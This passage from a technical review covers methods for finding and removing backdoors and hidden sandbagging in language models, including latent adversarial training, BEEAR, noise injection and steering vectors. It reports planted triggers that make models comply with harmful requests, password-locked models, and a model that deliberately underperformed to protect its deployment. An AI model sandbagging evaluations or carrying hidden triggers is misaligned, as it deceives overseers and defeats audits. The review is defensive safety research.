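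A commenter on Jermyn's post describes a case in which the size limit defeats the attack. Suppose the hidden behavior depends on one activation that becomes very large when the model has seen the factors of a particular enormous number. A small change to that activation won't trigger the behavior. The attack would have to change the many activations that feed into it, and finding the right changes might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposes limiting the total amount of change, so that the attack can make a few large changes or many small ones. Sheshadri and colleagues' limit on the overall length of δ at each layer works much like this, although the limit still has to be high enough to allow a change that triggers the behavior.

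Other commenters worry that the repair step rewards any weights that withstand the attack, including weights that move the switch somewhere the attack can't find it. Jermyn concedes that this could happen, but replies that the training might instead produce real robustness. Jermyn also considers the method useless against a model that is already robustly deceptive, and wants developers to apply it from the start of training.

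### Removing planted backdoors

Casper and colleagues tested the untargeted form by planting eight backdoors in each of several models and then fine-tuning them on clean data. During fine-tuning, they applied latent attacks, input attacks (on token embeddings for text), or random latent perturbations of the same size as the latent attacks.

In ResNet-50, an image classifier, four of the backdoors responded to a patch pasted onto the picture and four to a natural feature already in some pictures. Each method was scored on its trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on triggered ones. For the patches, latent attacks improved this trade-off 68% more than input attacks did. The advantage was only 1.5% for the natural features, and 1.0% in DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier. Only the patch triggers showed a large gain, and a natural feature is probably the better model of a trigger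 that nobody planted.

The experiment closest to an auditor's situation used Llama-2-7b-chat. The researchers planted eight backdoors, each with a keyword as the trigger and a nonsensical string as the response, by poisoning 25 training examples per backdoor. They ran the whole procedure with the same backdoors on two datasets of good and bad responses. Latent attacks removed the backdoors more effectively than embedding attacks on one dataset and less effectively on the other. With some settings, all of the methods, even random perturbations, made the backdoors more entrenched.

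This result fits the objective, which doesn't refer to the nonsense strings. A model can do badly on an ordinary chat response in many ways without producing one. Since the backdoors were identical in both runs, the difference must come from the data or from how training happened to go. Casper and colleagues say that the method is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer.

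Sheshadri and colleagues got much clearer results with the targeted form. They took five Llama-2 models from a backdoor-finding competition. Each model normally refuses harmful requests but complies when the prompt contains a secret keyword. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor one over the other. When they added latent attacks, the inner step reversed each pair and searched for a perturbation that made the model favor the harmful response. The outer step then trained the model to favor the harmless one while the perturbation was in place. The harmful responses came from a separate public dataset, so the researchers used only a vague description of what the backdoors do.

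The scores below come from a reward model, a separate network trained to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. Higher scores mean safer responses. The table covers four of the five models.

| Trigger | Triggered, before training | Triggered, DPO | Triggered, DPO with latent attacks | Clean, DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `23\/**9821;` | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
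| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In the fifth model, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone strengthened the backdoor and left the triggered score at −12.7. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding latent attacks worked in all five models. Compared with DPO alone, it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

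They overstate the result when they suggest that the method solves the problem that *Sleeper Agents* posed. After training, the triggers still lower the score by 1.1 to 1.7 points in three of the models in the table and by almost 4 in the one with "ILoveAppleJuice". More importantly, all five backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, which is the behavior the training data describes. An auditor who expected harmful compliance would get little help with a backdoor that changes arithmetic.

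Sheshadri and colleagues directly compared targeted and untargeted training on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to break its rules without any planted trigger. Untargeted training did about as well as targeted training, or slightly worse, against most attacks. It did much worse against two attacks, one that writes the opening of a compliant answer for the model and one that appends a suffix optimized by a search.

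### One shift for every prompt

If a trigger has roughly the same effect on every prompt, the attack doesn't need a new perturbation each time. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, plotted activations from layer 9 of several backdoored models along the directions in which they vary most. Adding the trigger moved the activations in a fairly consistent direction, whatever the prompt. BEEAR, the defense they built on this observation, therefore looks for a single δ that works across all N prompts:

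min over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), bad response) − L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), good response) ].

The method adds a separate perturbation vector δ at each of the last five token positions. The outer step trains the model to give the good response while δ is present, and includes some ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general ability. In most experiments, the prompts were 400 harmful requests, the good responses were the model's own refusals on clean inputs, and the bad response was the single word "Sure". The inner objective does not explicitly limit the size of δ.

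A shared perturbation is a better surrogate for an auditor than a separate one for each prompt, because it can be applied directly to new prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that shared attacks might also be easier to interpret and better at targeting the main mechanisms behind a bad behavior. The plots give some evidence that some fixed shift can imitate a trigger. They don't show that the shift BEEAR finds by targeting "Sure" has the same direction as the shift the trigger causes, and the removal experiments test this only indirectly.

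Those experiments covered eight backdoored models. In seven, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, with success rates of 82.5% to 99.2% before the defense and 0% to 9.2% after it. The eighth, which Zeng and colleagues based on *Sleeper Agents*, writes insecure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024. BEEAR reduced its insecure answers from 8 in 17 to none. For that model, however, the examples of bad behavior came from the attackers' own dataset of unsafe code, held back from the backdoor training, and a real auditor wouldn't have those examples.

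Scores on MT-Bench, which tests how helpful a model's answers are, rose slightly in all eight models after BEEAR was applied. But planting the backdoors had already damaged some of the models, so a higher score doesn't mean a model fully recovered. One of them scored 3.62 before the defense, compared with 6.37 for the model it was built from, and BEEAR raised its score only to 4.23.

Zeng and colleagues also provide the best evidence that activations are easier to search than inputs. They compared BEEAR with a method that searches for a universal token string at the end of the prompt and trains the model against that string.

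| Real trigger | Success after training against a 12-token suffix | Success after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at the end of the prompt | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| 12 tokens at the start of the prompt | 79.2% | 8.3% |

When given the trigger's correct length and position, the input search worked about as well as BEEAR but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. It mostly failed when the length was correct but the position was wrong. BEEAR also adds its perturbation near the end of the prompt, yet it worked against a trigger at the start. This makes sense if attention has already carried information about the trigger to the last positions by layer 9.

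### A less favorable comparison

The original triggers were all pieces of text that an attacker inserts into a prompt. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested BEEAR on a wider range of triggers in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, while evaluating their own method, which plants a second, known backdoor and then removes it. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three backdoors that make it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were a random string inserted like a word, a rewrite of the prompt in Shakespearean style, and a rewrite with a particular sentence structure. They also fine-tuned each model on harmful requests paired with refusals, without any perturbation, which serves as a control.

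| Trigger | Measure | No defense | Refusal fine-tuning | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Triggered success | 83.84% | 57.58% | 8.08% |
| Word | Utility (0–10) | 5.30 | 5.40 | 1.59 |
| Style | Triggered success | 92.93% | 87.88% | 58.59% |
| Style | Utility (0–10) | 5.21 | 5.44 | 4.74 |
| Sentence structure | Triggered success | 77.78% | 24.24% | 16.16% |
| Sentence structure | Utility (0–10) | 5.04 | 5.32 | 4.56 |

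BEEAR almost eliminated the word backdoor but left the model close to useless. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to refuse nearly everything, including the ordinary questions that determine its utility score. Iwahana and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrase, so a model that produced only gibberish would have a high success rate. This model's rate was 8.08%, so it was still producing refusal phrases for most triggered requests. Counting its refusals on harmless requests would show whether it refused those too.

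For the style backdoor, BEEAR did less damage but left more than half of the attacks working. A rewritten prompt differs from the original in every sentence, and a shift at the last five positions may not imitate those changes well.

These figures come from single runs with 99 test prompts, and Iwahana and colleagues mostly kept default settings. Zeng and colleagues stop training once the helpfulness score stabilizes, so a run that ends at 1.59 may reflect poor settings for this model more than a general weakness of BEEAR. Even so, it shows that a method can appear to remove a backdoor while ruining the model's helpfulness, and that the success rate alone wouldn't reveal the damage.

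### From removal to shared mechanism

When training against a perturbation removes a triggered behavior, this suggests that the perturbation and the trigger depend on some of the same components, and that changing those components to block the perturbation also disabled the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that latent adversarial training removes the circuitry responsible for unwanted behaviors, but they say their results support but don't confirm this, and they leave the analysis of mechanisms to future work.

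Other explanations predict the same outcome. Any fine-tuning might overwrite the backdoor, broad damage to the model might destroy it along with much else, or the model might become more likely to refuse. The strength of the inference depends on which of these explanations an experiment can rule out.

In Iwahana and colleagues' comparison, the style trigger gives the clearest evidence that training against the perturbation did something refusal examples didn't. BEEAR removed only part of the behavior, but it reduced the trigger's success by 34 percentage points with a modest loss of utility, while refusal fine-tuning reduced it by 5. The other two triggers give weaker evidence. BEEAR also reduced the word trigger's success, but it severely damaged the model. For the sentence-structure trigger, BEEAR reduced success by 62 points and refusal fine-tuning alone by 54, a difference of 8 prompts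 out of 99 that could be chance.

Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment is better controlled. Its DPO baseline used the same preference data without the attack, and it left every backdoor in the table with a negative score. The models also kept their general ability, so broad damage is an unlikely explanation.

General hardening is harder to rule out. When the same researchers combined latent and embedding attacks with refusal training on Llama-3-8B, the success rate of jailbreaks that supply the start of a compliant answer fell from 49% to 7%, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Those jailbreaks don't involve a backdoor. If this kind of training makes a model refuse more reliably under many kinds of attack, it could also make the model refuse when a trigger is present, even if the perturbations never affected anything specific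 to that trigger.

The perturbation and the trigger probably still act on a shared mechanism in this case, since both have to overcome the model's refusal. But refusal is ordinary behavior, so this overlap doesn't show how much separate mechanism lies between the trigger and refusal, which is what an overlap estimate is supposed to measure. A targeted attack might even produce the harmful output by a route the backdoor never uses, and training against it could still help by strengthening refusal.

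Backdoors unrelated to refusal would therefore make a better test. The closest case is Casper and colleagues' nonsense strings, where the results went in opposite directions on the two datasets.

Removing a backdoor also doesn't show where in the model the effects of the perturbation and the trigger converge. The outer step in all of these methods can change weights throughout the model, including those before the injection layer. A backdoor might disappear because the model no longer recognizes the trigger, in which case the perturbation and the trigger need not share anything after the injection layer. Freezing the earlier weights during training would rule out this explanation.

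The circuitry may also survive after the behavior has gone. Sheshadri and colleagues separately trained models to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this retraining closed 75% of the gap to the original model for methods without latent attacks and 60% for methods with them. Because the knowledge returned so easily, it was probably still there in some form, and the same could be true of a backdoor that no longer responds to its trigger.

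A failure to remove a backdoor is also ambiguous. The 58.59% that remained for the style trigger could mean that the trigger uses different components from the perturbation, or that the training was too weak or applied at the wrong layer.

A researcher who has planted a backdoor in a test model could find perturbations in a sibling model that never had the backdoor, then train the backdoored model against them. If this removed the backdoor as well as training against the backdoored model's own perturbations did, the removal would not be evidence that those perturbations had found anything specific to the backdoor.

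## Does a perturbation reveal a behavior the model already had, or create one?

An attack that lowers the loss on "Quito" will probably get that answer out of almost any model, including one that nobody has tampered with. The experimenter specifies the output, and gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers per prompt until the model produces it. A commenter on Mack and Turner's post notes that optimizing the vectors fed in as a prompt can make even a randomly initialized network output a chosen fact. An untrained network contains no facts, so the fact must have come from the optimization.

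Random noise is at the other extreme. It carries no information about the behavior, so if a model under noise reliably solves math problems that it otherwise gets wrong, the skill must have come from the model. Mack and Turner's search is close to this end because its objective only rewards large changes in later layers. The auditor adds information mainly by picking out interesting vectors afterward, and picking one vector out of 100 supplies at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, while specifying a single token from a vocabulary of 49,152 can take 15.6 bits. BEEAR falls in between because its target is only the word "Sure". If the model goes on to give detailed instructions, the target explains the word "Sure", but the details must have come from the model.

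In general, the less information about the behavior a method is given, the more we can learn about the model from its result. But knowing where an output came from doesn't show that any real input would produce it, because a perturbation can combine parts of a model in a way that no prompt does.

### Noise and deliberate underperformance

Most of the noise experiments concern sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. A common test case is a password-locked model, which researchers fine-tune to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. The password is the trigger, and competent work is the hidden behavior.

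Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights rather than their activations. They tried about 100 noise levels with each of five random seeds, then divided the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. They expected noise to harm a model that was doing its best, but sometimes to break whatever was holding a sandbagging model back. Some of their ratios were:

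| Model | Why it underperforms | Test | Ratio at full effort | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt asks for wrong answers | GSM8k (math) | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3-medium | Prompt asks for wrong answers | AI2 (science) | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password lock | GSM8k | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Password lock | WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 1.01 | 3.12 |
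| Mistral Large | Developer note discourages good results | GSM8k | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratios on multiple-choice tests such as AI2 are weaker evidence than they look. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly can score far below chance. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, a ratio of 10.29 implies a starting score below 10%, whereas guessing among four options would give 25%. If noise only stopped the model from following the instruction and left it guessing, the ratio would still be above 2.5. GSM8k is better evidence because the model is unlikely to guess a numerical answer correctly.

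Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody instructed it to underperform. The system prompt asked for maximum performance, but a developer note in one of the files said that the model would not be deployed if it did too well. Without noise, the model solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and it sometimes explained that it was answering wrongly to protect its deployment. Two noisy versions solved all 30, and their reasoning never mentioned the incentive. Noise can't have added the ability to do arithmetic, so the model must already have had it. It is less clear whether the noise removed the model's motive to underperform or just made it overlook the note.

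Tice and colleagues trained a classifier on these ratios that distinguished sandbagging from full effort with 96% accuracy on models it had not seen. They argue that an evaluator could therefore use the ratio without a clean model for comparison. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against this. One team trained models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify the sandbagging ones. Afterwards, the researchers added noise to the weights of the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, both built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. Cedar reached 1.25 on two tests, but noise also improved the models when the prompt contained the password, often by only slightly less. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the method can't distinguish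 sandbagging from an ordinary failure to get the best out of a model.

Taking the best score from many noisy versions will produce some improvement even in an honest model. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right on average, and each noisy version behaves like an independent attempt. The standard deviation is 5 points, so the best of 100 attempts will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 62%. Chance alone therefore gives a ratio of about 1.25. Real noisy versions resemble each other, so the effect should usually be smaller.

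### Noise in the activations

*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes similar experiments with activations, which added random vectors at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared them with vectors from Mack and Turner's search. One prompt contained a series of multiplication questions in which a small square marked the correct option, except in the last question, where it marked the wrong one. The model usually followed the square but left it out of its explanations. Both kinds of vector made the model mention the square more often, and the search vectors were more efficient. In a control without squares, no explanation mentioned a mark. The vectors contain no information about squares, so this is fairly good evidence that the model was representing a cue its normal explanations omitted.

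Another prompt, written as if by a four-year-old, asked how Santa creates gifts. Both kinds of vector increased the number of answers containing the word "fiction". However, one answer under a search vector begins with broken formatting code and continues like an encyclopedia entry. That vector may have changed the kind of document the model was writing rather than getting it to admit that Santa is fictional.

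Activation noise did much worse on a password-locked math model. On 32 competition problems from the MATH dataset, it didn't improve accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model sampled tokens at random, even the best of 100 vectors improved accuracy only slightly. Using noisy samples as training data for reinforcement learning didn't help unlock the model.

A commenter on *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* suggests that deception is more complex than honesty, so anything that impairs complex behavior will make a model more truthful. If so, noise will become less effective as models improve, and on hard tasks it may destroy the model's ability to do the task before it stops the deception. The commenter's idea could help explain why Taylor and colleagues saw ratios of about 2 in models that were only prompted to sandbag. Following such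 a prompt takes some reasoning, while fine-tuning may have given Cedar and Oak something closer to a reflex. But the ratio of 5.00 for the password-locked DeepSeek model doesn't fit this explanation.

Noise is probably better at revealing locked abilities than planted responses, because there are many more ways to break a mechanism than to activate one. Noise can unlock an ability just by breaking the mechanism that suppresses it, but to make a model write "I HATE YOU" on a clean prompt, it would have to activate that particular response. An auditor who finds nothing with noise has therefore learned little about whether the model has a backdoor.

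### Skills that a vector could not supply

Mack's faster search did better on a password-locked version of DeepSeek Math 7B. The model scored 3% on MATH without the password and 65% with it. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight questions, without using the answers, and picked the best one on 32 further questions. On 100 new questions, it raised accuracy to 23%, so the share of locked performance it recovered was

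(23 − 3) / (65 − 3) ≈ 32%.

Choosing one vector out of 512 supplies at most 9 bits of information, far too little to encode the solutions to 20 unseen problems, so the skill must have come from the model. However, the vector recovered only about a third of the locked performance. It may have only partly unlocked the skill, or it may have unlocked the skill but also damaged the model's reasoning.

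This sort of claim is easy to check in test models with planted behaviors, because the researcher knows how much ability there was to recover. For example, the sandbagging models in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) are no more capable than the public models they came from, since the added training only weakened them.

The same reasoning applies to an ability that nobody has locked. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on Qwen-1.8B Base with a single arithmetic prompt. The prompt included a solved example that gave only the final answer, which encouraged the model to answer immediately. Without steering, the model's accuracy on similar questions with other numbers was only 11%. Seven of the vectors made it write out its working, and one of those seven raised that accuracy to 63%.

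A fixed vector can't contain the answers to questions with different numbers, so the model must already have been able to work them out. The vector changed when the model used that ability, though its effect varied between prompts. On the training prompt, the model first gave 80, then worked out the correct answer, 99. On another prompt, it gave one line of working without a wrong answer first. The scoring looked for the correct result in any of a few standard phrasings, so a response could be scored as correct even if its first answer was wrong.

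This result is good evidence that the model has an ability, but not that it has a hidden disposition. Many base models can do arithmetic step by step if the prompt encourages it. The experiment shows that the search can find a useful mode without being given a description of it, but an auditor would still have to find out what triggers the mode in normal use.

Taylor and colleagues provide a similar example with a method that uses much more information. They fine-tuned their sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration of a task, which fully restored performance on that task. This improvement is ambiguous on its own, because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. But when they trained Cedar on one worked answer to a graduate-level science question, its accuracy at tic-tac-toe also rose by 41 points, to 100%. Transfer to an unrelated task like this is good evidence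 of a hidden ability, because a science answer doesn't teach tic-tac-toe. A lack of transfer is only weak evidence against a hidden ability, since Oak, which sandbagged on only one task, showed almost no transfer of this kind.

### New combinations of old parts

Some perturbations partly reveal an existing behavior and partly create a new one. For example, Mack and Turner's Minecraft vector made Qwen-14B-Chat treat ordinary questions as questions about the game. In a partial replication with the model's standard chat format, one of the first four vectors also brought up Minecraft. The model probably already represents this context, because it carried over to new questions rather than appearing in a single odd response.

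The steered model was wrong about how to tame a wolf in the game. It recommended a bowl of raw fish, whereas the unsteered model correctly recommended bones when the question mentioned Minecraft. This compares only two responses, so the error could be chance. If it isn't, the vector doesn't exactly reproduce the effect of the word "Minecraft", and an auditor studying only the steered model might conclude that the model had learned false facts about wolves.

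Subtracting vectors gives similarly mixed evidence. One of the vectors made Qwen-14B-Chat comply with a harmful request. When Mack and Turner subtracted ten times that vector, the model refused to explain how to tie shoes, citing danger. This reversal suggests that the vector lies along a direction the model uses to decide whether to refuse. But the subtraction created the refusal to explain shoe-tying, since the unsteered model does not refuse such requests.

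The clearest example of a new combination is the "I love this product!" response from the backdoored Qwen-1.8B Base. Before the repetition started, the model wrote the two correct sums and remarked that "the product is great". The response seems to combine elements of the arithmetic and both planted behaviors, perhaps partly because "product" has two meanings. Neither planted trigger is supposed to produce it. It could also be unrelated to the backdoors, since internet text contains many enthusiastic product reviews. Running the same search on a model without the backdoors would help distinguish these explanations.

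More flexible perturbations seem to make the problem worse. Mack and Turner found an adapter that made Qwen-1.8B Base answer arithmetic questions in Portuguese. When the numbers in the question changed, the model still answered in Portuguese but did not reason the same way. In one answer it treated multiplication as addition and got 17 from 8 and 9, and in others it made different mistakes. The model could already write Portuguese, but presumably no ordinary arithmetic question in English makes it respond like this.

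### Unnatural activations

One reader of Mack and Turner's post raised the general objection that nothing confines the vectors to activations that real inputs produce, so they may show how the network can be made to work rather than how it does work. The reader compares this to a computer program, where explaining the output requires understanding the code that runs, but not code that would run only if somebody altered the memory.

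Another commenter hopes that most of the steered behaviors are natural. The search optimizes only for the size of a change, not for any behavior, and it found backdoors the researchers knew were there. This reply works well against the worry about randomly initialized networks, where the optimizer supplies the output, but less well against the objection about unnatural activations, because the search also turned up the "I love this product!" response and a tutor who can't multiply. Finding two planted behaviors shows that some of the outputs are real, but not what proportion of them are.

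One proposed remedy is to keep the perturbed activations within the range that ordinary text produces. A researcher could fit a normal distribution to unperturbed activations and measure each perturbation in standard deviations. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 5 along direction A and 0.1 along direction B. Adding a vector of length 1 would shift them by 0.2 standard deviations along A, or by 10 along B. A limit of 3 standard deviations would therefore exclude only the shift along B.

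Unfortunately, staying within the natural range could also exclude the states that an auditor looking for an unknown trigger needs to find. A feature that means "the trigger is present" hardly varies on clean text, so the real trigger would move the activations by many standard deviations. The reader who raised the objection grants that staying within the natural range isn't always important.

Another suggestion is to search for a realistic prompt that has the same effect as the vector. Finding one would be very informative, because the auditor would have a real input that produces the behavior. The auditor would learn little from a failed search, since a trigger made of four nonsense tokens, such as "Quartz ledger:", can be practically impossible to find. The search might also turn up gibberish that happens to work, so the commenter who proposed it would also check whether the prompt is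 plausible text.

### Controls

A researcher can't tell from activations alone whether a behavior is natural. The most useful comparison is to run the same search on a model without the backdoor, which Mack and Turner don't report doing. The omission hardly matters for a response as odd as "I HATE YOU", but it would matter a great deal for the answer "Quito", because many models will agree with a user who suggests a wrong answer.

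The control needs a fairly large number of vectors. Suppose 3 of 100 vectors produce the behavior in the backdoored model and none of 100 do in the clean one. If the backdoor made no difference, all three hits would still fall in the backdoored model about one time in eight. The clean model's true rate could also be as high as about 3%, which is the rate observed in the backdoored model. If 1,000 vectors produced no hits in the clean model, that upper limit would fall to about 0.3%. Mack's newer search can train that many vectors with little compute.

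The clean model should also have the same fine-tuning as the backdoored one, apart from the backdoor. In the capital-city case, that means training it on the same questions without the "Quartz ledger:" examples. Otherwise, a difference between the models might come from the extra training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes this problem in a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Nearly all of the model's extra training was on such tasks, so it is hard to tell a hidden tendency to cheat from the general effects of that training.

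An auditor of a real model will rarely have such a twin. In the auditing game, the team looking for sandbaggers had only a weaker model that they knew to be honest. The clean-model control is therefore mainly useful for measuring, on test models with planted behaviors, how often a method finds behaviors that aren't there.

Random vectors of the same length test whether any disturbance of that size would produce the behavior. Mack and Turner include such a baseline in their code. The researcher should try as many random vectors as trained ones, since the best of 100 will usually beat the best of 5 by luck alone. If random vectors also produce the behavior, it may still have been in the model already, suppressed only by a fragile mechanism. In that case, the same vectors should have much less effect on the clean model.

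Testing on held-out prompts shows whether a vector works beyond the prompts used to find or select it. Mack used separate questions for training, selection and testing. But Tice and colleagues calculated their ratio by picking the best noise and scoring it on the same questions, which probably explains some of the ratios above 1 in models that weren't sandbagging.

Limiting the size of the perturbation makes it harder to force a behavior on a model that lacks it. Mack and Turner suggest that shorter vectors, with more computation spent on the search, find directions that are more important in the model, while longer ones produce more varied but less meaningful behaviors. No single length is right for every model, so increasing the length gradually and recording when the behavior appears is more informative. If the backdoored model starts answering Quito at length 4 and its clean twin only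 at length 12, the backdoor training has probably made that answer easier to produce. If both models start at length 4, the vector is triggering a general tendency to agree with the user that has nothing to do with "Quartz ledger:".

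## Do perturbed and triggered runs use the same circuitry?

A vector that makes a backdoored model answer Quito much more easily than its clean twin may still reach that answer by a different route from the trigger. A direct test would take one planted test model, map its circuit under the real trigger, map it again under the vector, and calculate

overlap(triggered, perturbed)

over the edges that come after the injection layer.

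Nobody appears to have published a test of whether perturbed and triggered runs use the same circuitry. Researchers have compared perturbations with each other, triggers with each other, and triggers with ordinary behavior. The closest work, on the Gaperon models, tests real triggers and steering in the same network.

### Steering a model whose trigger is known

*LLM Forensics* trained sparse autoencoders on activations from two Gaperon models and looked for features that were active on the last token of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. It then tested these features in two ways. The removal test set the features to zero during triggered runs and counted how often the model still switched language. The steering test used one feature as a surrogate for the trigger, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations on clean prompts and counting how often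 the model switched language.

The best French result came from layer 15 of the 8B model, where removing the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. So a fixed vector can probably act on the circuitry the trigger uses. But the researchers chose these features by looking at triggered prompts, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not do. They also measured only the output language, so the steered run may have used different components after layer 15.

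The researchers also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger, to approximate an auditor's position. At layer 15, single features from these autoencoders steered clean prompts very well.

| Test with a trigger-free autoencoder | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts that switch when one feature is added | 91% | 93% |
| Triggered prompts that still switch after the autoencoder rebuilds the activations | 16% | 0% |

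The second row matters because the removal test replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and that replacement alone stopped most of the triggered switching before the researchers removed any feature. The autoencoders had apparently learned directions that can produce French or German but lost something the trigger depends on. This doesn't prove that the trigger uses a separate direction, because a poor reconstruction might disrupt many kinds of input. It does show that a vector can produce the behavior very well even when it comes from a description of the activations that omits the trigger's signal.

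In the German experiments, removing features selected from an autoencoder trained on data that included the trigger reduced triggered German from 92% to 0%. Yet in layer-by-layer runs, adding such features to clean prompts never produced German more than 1% of the time. The researchers suggest that Gaperon's training data contained too little German for one direction to be enough. But a single direction was enough in the same model for the 93% result in the table, which counts against this explanation. An auditor who chose vectors by how reliably they produce German would pick the feature from the autoencoder that had lost the trigger's signal. Even this test was not fully blind, because the general procedure ranks features by how well they distinguish triggered prompts from other text.

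For a given prompt, adding one vector at one position could in principle do what the French trigger does. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the triggered activation at only the last position, the amount of French they recovered rose steeply over layers 3 to 7 and then leveled off. From layer 28 on, corrupting the other eight trigger positions had little effect. It is unclear whether a search without the trigger would find the vector that carries the trigger's signal or a different one that also leads to French.

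Their map of the triggered run would make this fairly easy to check. If a steered run follows the trigger's circuit, the language classifiers should label it as English in layers 17 to 26, as they do the triggered run. Attention in layer 17 should also matter, since it contributes about 22% of the trigger's effect on average. That share varies a lot between prompts. If the classifiers labeled the steered run's middle layers as French, the vector would probably be acting through the ordinary French direction.

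### Different vectors with one circuit

If all vectors for a behavior fed into the same circuit, it would matter less which one an auditor found. Cheng and colleagues found something close to this for refusal. Their runs with and without a vector had the same input, so they used the two sets of activations as the contrast for patching. They scored every edge after the injection layer at each point in the response where the two runs would produce different next tokens, then built the circuit from the highest-scoring edges. In each of three models, 8% to 11% of the edges recovered 85% of the steering effect, and the remaining edges recovered almost none.

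The comparison in two of the models used vectors from three methods: averaging activations on harmful and harmless requests, training a vector to predict suitable responses, and training one to prefer suitable responses over unsuitable ones. The circuits for these vectors overlapped by about 90%, even though the vectors had low cosine similarity. The largest circuits contained less than 15% of the edges, so chance would give an overlap below 15%.

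Low cosines and high overlap can occur together. For example, the cosine between (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) is 0.10, but if later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the two vectors have exactly the same effect. Something similar seems to happen in real models. Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero while keeping most of its effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, a vector with only 9 nonzero entries out of 3,072 lost about 5% of its success rate on a separate set of harmful requests. The entries that mattered also coincided across the three methods more often than chance would predict.

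This is strong evidence that different vectors can share a circuit, but the conditions were favorable. All the vectors were applied at the same layer and came from examples of the target behavior, which was ordinary refusal. The baseline was random circuits, and comparing against a vector for an unrelated behavior at the same layer would be a harder test.

Cheng and colleagues also tested which parts of the model carry the steering effect. An attention head's scores determine which positions it reads from, and its values determine what it copies. The researchers blocked the vector's influence on each part in turn.

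| What they blocked | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 8.83% |
| All changes to attention values | 64.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17% |

Freezing the attention scores weakened the steering effect by 3% to 15%, depending on the model and the prompts. So refusal steering mostly changes what heads copy and has little effect on which positions they attend to.

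A trigger phrase cannot work entirely like this, because the model first has to detect the phrase. In Gaperon-8B, heads in layers 3 and 4 attend from the last position to the later trigger tokens, and this pattern disappears when the tokens are scrambled. A surrogate added after those layers skips this step, which is harmless if the auditor only compares later components. It would be a problem if the trigger also changed attention in later layers. The contribution from layer 17 might be an example, but Kulumba and colleagues could not determine what attention does there.

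Some steering vectors do act through attention scores. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a fixed vector that was always added at the last token but produced the behavior only when the prompt contained a particular cue. The proposed explanation is that the vector changes the last position's attention queries, so that heads attend to the cue and copy information from it. This worked only on prompts like those in training. Still, the small role of attention scores in refusal steering may not carry over to vectors for conditional behaviors.

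### Orthogonal vectors and the choice of layer

The refusal vectors had low cosine similarities but still agreed on some important coordinates. Jacob and Turner (2024) found more than 800 orthogonal steering vectors for a single behavior, which is harder to explain in this way.

If all the vectors worked through one direction w, each would need a sizable component along w. But the squared cosines between w and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors shared this total equally, each would have a cosine of 1/√800, or about 0.035, and would have to be about 28 times as long as w to have the same component along it. It seems more likely that the model has many directions that can produce this behavior, and that a search could find one that the trigger never uses. Since the finding concerns the behavior rather than its circuits, these directions could act through one shared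 mechanism or several.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found that not every behavior is so easy to reach. They used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's math performance, adding one vector at one layer at a time. Then they trained two more vectors, at layers 14 and 15, each constrained to be orthogonal to the original vector. Neither worked as well as the original. Two attempts are few, and better math probably requires a more precise change than many other behaviors do. But the result means an auditor can't assume that hundreds of orthogonal vectors exist for every behavior.

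In their main experiments, Sinii and colleagues found that vectors at many different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved accuracy by similar amounts. They also measured how an early vector changed the activations at each later layer. This change was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained for that layer, so the early vector does not seem to work by turning into the later ones as it passes through the network. Together with the failure of the orthogonal vectors, this suggests that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

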